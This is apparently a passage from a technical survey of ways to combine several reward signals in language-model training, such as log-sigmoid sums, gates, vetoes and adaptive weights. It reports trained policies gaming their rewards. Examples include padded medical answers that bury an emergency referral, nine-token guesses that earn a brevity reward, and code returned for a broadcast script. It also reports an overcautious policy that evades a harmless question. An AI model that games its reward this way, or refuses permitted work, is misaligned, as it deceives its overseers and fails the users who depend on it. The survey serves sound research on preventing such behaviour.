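Wang and colleagues tested the sum with the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models from their single-attribute experiments. The two goals conflict. A refusal is harmless but rarely helpful, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* found that models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Partly because of this conflict, Wang and colleagues drew their PPO prompts only from the helpfulness data.

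They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores,

w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness,

trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the ones that did best on their own test. That was w = 0.5 for best-of-k, with k up to 191, and w = 0.6 for PPO. They then chose reference values to match, with a higher one for helpfulness under PPO.

A response counted as a win if the larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored it above the base policy's medians for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The base policy would win 25% of the time if the two scores were independent, but it wins less often because they are negatively correlated.

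The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum under both best-of-k and PPO, and it produced more balanced responses. When Wang and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, responses obtained with the transformed sum clustered where the scores were similar, while those obtained with the raw sum more often scored high on one attribute and much lower on the other. This shift towards balance appeared for both best-of-191 and PPO at about 14 nats, although their overall distributions looked quite different because best-of-k can only pick from what the base policy already writes.

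An example shows why no choice of w achieves this. Suppose responses P, Q and R have centred scores of (1, 1), (5, −2) and (−2, 5). Only P is above the median on both. The weighted raw sum ranks P above Q only if w is below 3/7, and above R only if w is above 4/7, so every weight ranks P below at least one of them. The log-sigmoid sum is −0.63 for P and −2.13 for Q and R, so P ranks first.

### Less hacking or a better combination?

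The log-sigmoid also reduces overoptimization of a single reward model, so a higher win rate on two attributes doesn't by itself establish an AND effect. The transformed sum was already ahead in best-of-k and in PPO at low KL divergence. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there mainly to the AND effect, because a policy that close to the base policy has had little opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors. By the bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, even best-of-191 has a KL divergence of at most 4.3 nats from the base policy.

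Best-of-k also supports this conclusion, because the log-sigmoid never changes the winner when there is only one reward model. Any improvement with two must therefore come from how the scores combine.

This doesn't quite rule out reduced reward hacking as an explanation. A lopsided response like Q wins because of one extreme score, and extreme scores are the most likely to be wrong, so a rule that avoids lopsided responses also avoids some errors. Best-of-k can also lead to overoptimization when k is large, so the advantage at small k is the clearest evidence for the AND effect.

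The test also favors the transform. With best-of-k, the reference values were the medians on both attributes, and the test counted responses above both medians, although it scored them with a different reward model. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might rank the methods differently. On the other hand, tuning w on the test itself helped the raw sum, and Wang and colleagues didn't search for the best reference values.

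The gap widened far from the base policy, where reward hacking clearly contributed. The raw-sum policy's win rate fell as KL divergence grew. Its harmlessness scores became very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. To keep its helpfulness scores up as well, the policy exploited the helpfulness reward model more than a policy trained on helpfulness alone did. Adding raw scores thus caused more overoptimization than training on a single attribute, and adding transformed scores reduced it.

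### Where the sum behaves like plain addition

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, compared the log-sigmoid sum with a plain average for predicting which of two responses people prefer. Both combined scores from the same three open reward models. On comparisons from LM-Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots, the log-sigmoid sum was right 56.6% of the time and the average 56.5%. On a second set of human preferences, the figures were 59.5% and 58.9%. The best of the three reward models did better alone, at 60.4% and 60.2%. The researchers also measured how much each reward model contributed to the log-sigmoid sum, and found shares close to those in an average.

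This was a weak test of the AND effect, because two of the three models judged general quality and the third already combined several objectives into one score. They also used a single reference value per reward model for all prompts, which Wang and colleagues had found harmful. Before applying the transformation, they rescaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1, which keeps most of them on a short, fairly straight stretch of the curve near its bend.

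The AND effect disappears when the scores are yes-or-no verdicts and training uses GRPO. The log-sigmoid transform only shifts and rescales such verdicts, so if two checks have the same reference value, their log-sigmoid sum is their plain sum, shifted and rescaled. GRPO removes the shift and the scale, so training on the log-sigmoid sum is identical to training on the plain sum. Different reference values would rescale the two checks by different amounts, giving a weighted sum.

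Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that plain addition can fail badly in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, the model solved 63% of held-out problems within four attempts. With the two rewards added, it solved 22%, and its responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, containing only a guess at the answer. The policy learned to be brief at the expense of correctness because brevity is easier to achieve every time. When correctness had nine times the weight of brevity, the model still solved only 21%.

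Theorem 2 doesn't cover this case, because the input to the log-sigmoid should be log-odds. With a reference of 0, applying the log-sigmoid to verdicts implies that a response has a 50% chance of being good if it fails a check and a 73% chance if it passes. If the checks are certain, those probabilities should be 0 and 1. Their logarithms are minus infinity and zero, so a single failure would rule out a response however well it did on the other check.

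## Other ways to stop one attribute from paying for another

The log-sigmoid sum still lets a gain on one attribute offset a loss on another when a response is bad on both. Some researchers have tried to fix this by penalizing low scores more heavily, others by cancelling the whole reward after one serious failure.

### A steeper slope for low scores

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call their curve the Inada transform, after conditions that economists use to describe how people value a good such as bread. A further piece is worth almost nothing to someone with plenty, and an enormous amount to someone with none. In its general form, the transform has a threshold τ:

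- for a score r above τ: u = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where c = r − τ + 1 (or u = log c if γ = 1)
- for a score at or below τ: u = slope · (r − τ)

With γ = 1, a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0, the transformation becomes the curve from the section on risk. The researchers applied it only to the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. Below the threshold, losing one point of harmlessness lowers the total reward as much as losing two points of helpfulness. When harmlessness is 4 points above the threshold, gaining another point raises the total only as much as gaining 0.2 points of helpfulness.

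This lowers the score of a harmful response, but a high enough helpfulness score can still offset any amount of harm. A response with a harmlessness of −4 and a helpfulness of 9 gets −8 + 9 = 1. That is higher than the log 2, or 0.69, for a response with a harmlessness of 1 and a helpfulness of 0. With references of 0, the log-sigmoid sum would give the two responses −4.0 and −1.0, so the harmful one would score lower.

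Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, once with this reward and once with a plain sum of the two raw scores. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two policies' responses. The policy trained with the Inada transform won 75% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The table also includes results for other versions of the reward, each compared with the same raw-sum policy.

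| Change to the raw sum | Harmlessness: wins (ties) | Helpfulness: wins (ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Inada transform of harmlessness | 75% (55%) | 52% (19%) |
| the same, without the steeper lower slope | 88% (82%) | 7% (45%) |
| the same, without the upper curvature | 65% (52%) | 60% (16%) |
| lower slope of 3, no upper curvature | 25% (31%) | 61% (8%) |
| 1 added to every harmlessness score | 47% (65%) | 67% (22%) |
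| 3 added to every helpfulness score | 75% (61%) | 52% (26%) |

Taken at face value, the first three rows suggest that the kink at the threshold, where the slope drops from 2 to 1, had a larger effect than the flattening above it. Removing the steeper lower slope made the policy so evasive that it won only 7% of untied helpfulness comparisons, while removing the upper curvature made it more helpful and somewhat less harmless.

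The last two rows make this hard to trust, because adding 3 to the helpfulness scores gave the same two win rates as the Inada transform, even though adding a constant to every score does not change the optimal policy. Training runs evidently differ by this much for other reasons, perhaps because the value network has to adjust to the shift. The paper's standard errors, about one percentage point, account only for the sampling of comparisons.

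No constant shift brought helpfulness close to 7%, so that result may be real. But the effect of the slope reversed at a threshold of τ = 5, where the policy won 59% of the untied helpfulness comparisons without the steeper slope and 9% with it.

The raw-sum policy was also a weak baseline. When asked for hot dog toppings, it didn't suggest any, added a smiley face and said it was not a doctor. Any run that happened to exploit the reward models less would have compared well with it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also didn't try a plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness, which, for responses below the threshold, would have had much the same effect as the steeper slope.

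### Adding up a checklist

Compensation can be more harmful when the reward has thirty parts instead of two. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. The reward is usually a weighted sum, calculated by dividing the total weight of the criteria the response meets by the total weight of all the criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this sum on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO for 300 steps and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed, case-specific criteria similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising doctors and not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

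Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Mentioning one more checklist item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing. A policy could therefore omit the key decision, name one extra item and receive a clearly higher reward.

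Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A language model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which describes something that makes the response fail the group regardless of what else it contains. The response receives a group's weight only if it meets everything in the description. The researchers also tested grouping alone, keeping the original wording of every criterion.

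| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| one overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
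| weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. Rewriting the groups and adding failure clauses recovered another 1.9. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length was more a symptom than a cause of the problem. The untrained model still scored far higher on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds rewards across groups, and its policy still wrote three times as much as the untrained model.

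The row for an extra criterion complicates the case against sums, because adding that criterion to the plain weighted sum helped nearly as much as regrouping did. The criterion was that the response should answer the question, stay on topic and suit the person asking. It helped partly because it is almost the same as the doctors' criteria, but the result does show that the original checklist left out something important, which a better way of combining the existing criteria can't supply.

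The measured fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, agreed with doctors almost as often as doctors agreed with each other. The fall was 8 points instead of 28 with a second judge, from the same family as the one used in training. This second judge also rated ProRubric above the weighted sum.

Supervised training did far better on appropriateness than any of these rewards. Fine-tuning the model on a published set of good responses raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to 35.1, about level with ProRubric, though scores on some other benchmarks fell. Each response in that set had the highest rubric score of six candidates. Choosing among a few finished responses gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

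Results also varied by subject. In science, where a criterion might ask for a particular derivation, mentioning the right terms earned no credit. Training on the weighted sum still lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points, because policies padded their answers with real but unnecessary material. Grouping alone recovered about 3 of these points, and ProRubric recovered 7.5. In creative and practical writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

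### Credit for partial progress

A strict AND removes compensation within a group, but it also removes most of the reward for getting partway. Suppose a policy meets each criterion i in a group with probability p_i, independently of the others. The expected reward from the group is its weight times the product of these probabilities, so the gain from raising p_i slightly is proportional to

the group's weight × the product of all the other probabilities.

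If four equally weighted criteria make up the whole reward, raising the probability of meeting one of them from 50% to 60% adds 2.5 points out of 100 to the expected weighted sum, whatever the policy does on the other three. Under the strict AND, the same improvement adds more when the policy meets the other criteria more often. It adds 7.3 points if the policy independently meets each of the others 90% of the time, 1.25 points at 50% and less than 0.1 at 20%.

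This may explain why deleting the key advice lowered scores by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric. Many of the untrained model's answers were probably already failing that group, so they had no credit to lose.

GRPO makes the problem worse, because it gets no training signal from a prompt when all responses get the same reward. If each of the four probabilities is 50%, a response meets all four criteria 6% of the time, and all eight responses in a set each miss at least one criterion about 60% of the time. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, about two thirds of the sets had identical rewards. Appropriateness was no worse than with ProRubric, but coverage fell to 33.5.

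Two softer rules, giving partial credit in each group and asking the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10, produced about the same appropriateness as ProRubric's strict AND. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't claim that the strict rule is better. Preventing any criterion from earning a fixed amount on its own seems to have been enough in these experiments.

The log-sigmoid sum is a soft rule too. Raising one probability from 50% to 60% adds log 1.2, or 0.18, to the sum, no matter how low the other probabilities are.

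### Gates and vetoes

A developer who knows which criteria matter most can apply the strict rule to those alone. Suppose a medical checklist has four equally weighted criteria: telling the user to call an ambulance, and three minor ones. In the last column, a passed check counts as a 90% chance of being good and a failed check as a 10% chance, and these chances are multiplied, as in the log-sigmoid sum.

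| Response | Weighted sum | All must hold | Gate on the ambulance | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meets all four | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 66% |
| ambulance and one minor criterion | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| three minor criteria, no ambulance | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.3% |
| meets none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |

The weighted sum and the product both rank the response that omits the ambulance above the one that mentions it, because they count criteria and the response that omits it meets more of them. The strict AND gives both responses the same score as one that meets no criteria. Only the gate ranks them correctly, because it alone encodes that the ambulance is essential.

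*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate of this kind to train models that answer questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and a response can meet it fully, partly or not at all. The reward is the weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce it to zero.

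This gate is stricter than it looks because the method first stretches each criterion's scores to spread out the responses to a prompt. If the pass mark is 0.5 and the responses match a target text by 92% to 99%, the 92% match becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met. A response that scores lowest in its set on two such criteria gets no reward, even though it got both texts almost right.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with training that checks only the final answer. On three training sets, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. It also used more detailed criteria and a specially trained judge, so these gains don't show how much the gate contributed.

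Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a veto directly in *CARE*. At each training step, a judge looks for exploits by comparing the highest-scoring response with a good answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy returned Python code, which satisfied a criterion requiring "a script". The judge then added a criterion that the script must be a broadcast. Any response that fails an added criterion gets a reward of zero.

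The researchers also ran a version that counted the added criteria in the ordinary average. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.3 with the veto and 3.4 with the average. On InfoBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, it scored 82.9 with the veto and 80.8 with the average. Under averaging, a policy could keep breaking an added criterion and offset the lower score with higher scores on other criteria.

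A veto depends on accurate criteria. When the judge looked for exploits without the GPT-4.1 answers, human reviewers agreed with 67% of its decisions, compared with 99% when it had the answers. The InfoBench score then fell to 77.4, below the 81.2 reached by ordinary rubric training with no added criteria. A mistaken criterion lowers a good response's reward by a few points when it is part of an average, but removes the whole reward when it is a veto. *CARE* cites earlier rubric methods in which veto-style rewards worked, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* by Huang and colleagues (2025).

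### Changing the weights during training

Gates require someone to decide in advance which criteria are essential. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, instead set priorities from the training data. When they trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a moderate length, the total reward rose from 1.4 to 2.0 out of 3 over five training steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, much as the policy in *Multi-Reward Hacking* learned to be brief.

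Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weight of each reward as training goes on. The weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

- shortfall, which is large when the reward's average is below that of the other rewards
- volatility, which is large when the reward varies a lot relative to its average
- lack of progress, which is large when the average has stalled or fallen

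Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 90% have the right format and 90% have an acceptable length, and these rates have not changed recently. At the paper's default settings, the weights become about 2.7 for correctness and 0.14 for each of the others. A wrong answer with the right format and an acceptable length then scores 0.27, while a correct answer with neither scores 2.7. With equal weights of 1, they would score 2 and 1.

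Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 55.9% before training. It fell to 37.5% with equal weights and rose to 60.7% with AMRP. A fixed weighting that counted correctness twice as much as each other reward reached only 45.9%. The share of answers with the right format was 94% with equal weights and 70% with AMRP, partly because longer reasoning more often ran into the length limit. That trade-off is good if correctness matters most, but AMRP favours whichever reward is lagging, regardless of its importance. In this case, that was correctness.

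Part of the collapse came from the training algorithm. With PPO in place of GRPO, equal weights gave an accuracy of 54.3%, close to the untrained model, and AMRP gave 57.8%.

AMRP balances average rewards over many responses, so it doesn't require any one response to be good on everything. If half of a policy's answers were correct but untidy and the other half tidy but wrong, each reward would average 50% and the weights would be equal. A transform or a gate would penalise every answer.

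The gains were much smaller when the rewards came from a learned reward model that scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, so there was little imbalance to correct. AMRP improved the overall result by about half a point out of 100, measured by the same reward model that supplied the training rewards. Yuan and colleagues didn't test rewards that conflict strongly, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

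### Clipping scores to fit the group

One criterion can have far more influence than the others even when all are weighted equally. Some judges score each criterion by the log-odds of "yes" against "no", a measure of confidence that the response meets it. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap in this score between responses that meet a criterion and responses that don't. With the open model Mistral-7B as judge, the gap averaged 22 points but differed widely between criteria. When raw scores are summed, a criterion with a gap of 31 counts two and a half times as much as one with a gap of 12.5, only because it is easier for the judge to check.

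Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made the rankings worse, even though the researchers used the true answers to do it. The share of prompts for which the summed scores put every response in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors on the criteria where it is least confident.

Another approach, dual-centre clipping, pools the scores of all responses to a prompt on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It then raises every score below the low cluster's median to that median, lowers every score above the high cluster's median to that median, and adds up the results.

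For example, response P has log-odds of 3, 3 and −2 on three criteria, so it probably meets two of them. Response Q has −2, −2 and 12, so it probably meets only one. The raw sums are 4 for P and 8 for Q. The two medians are −2 and 3, so clipping reduces Q's 12 to 3 and its total to −1. P's total stays at 4, which is now the higher score.

A sigmoid would also put P first, since it turns each log-odds score into a probability of at most 1. But it is centered at zero for every prompt. If most scores for a prompt are strongly negative, the sigmoid maps nearly all of them to almost 0, so the differences between responses nearly disappear. The fixed reference values in earlier experiments caused the same problem.

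The first four result columns below show how often each rule put all the responses to a prompt in the right order, for two judges and two datasets. The last column shows scores on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, after GRPO training with each rule. The untrained model scored 43.3.

| Rule | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | WritingBench |
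|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of raw scores | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% | 45.8 |
| sum of sigmoids | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| dual-centre clipping | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% | 52.2 |

The sigmoid ranked responses slightly less accurately than raw scores in three of the four tests, which is mild evidence against saturating curves with a fixed bend. But as a training reward, the use that matters most, it beat raw scores by 2.7 points, several times the variation between training runs. A curve whose bend adapted to each prompt helped more than the fixed one.

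These tests provide little evidence about conjunction. Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria a response meets, so a response that misses the most important one can still rank first. Their sum of sigmoids also estimates this number. They didn't test the log-sigmoid sum, which is meant to track the chance of meeting all the criteria.

Clipping does limit how much one criterion can compensate for others, because no criterion can change the total by more than the distance between the two medians. One very confident "yes" can therefore offset at most one clear "no", whereas with raw scores it could offset several.

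It is uncertain whether clipping would prevent overoptimization in a longer run. The clipping limits move with the policy's scores, as they did in an experiment where Fu and colleagues clipped rewards around a running mean and the policy collapsed. Fan and colleagues trained for a single pass through their data, with a KL coefficient eight times larger than in that experiment.
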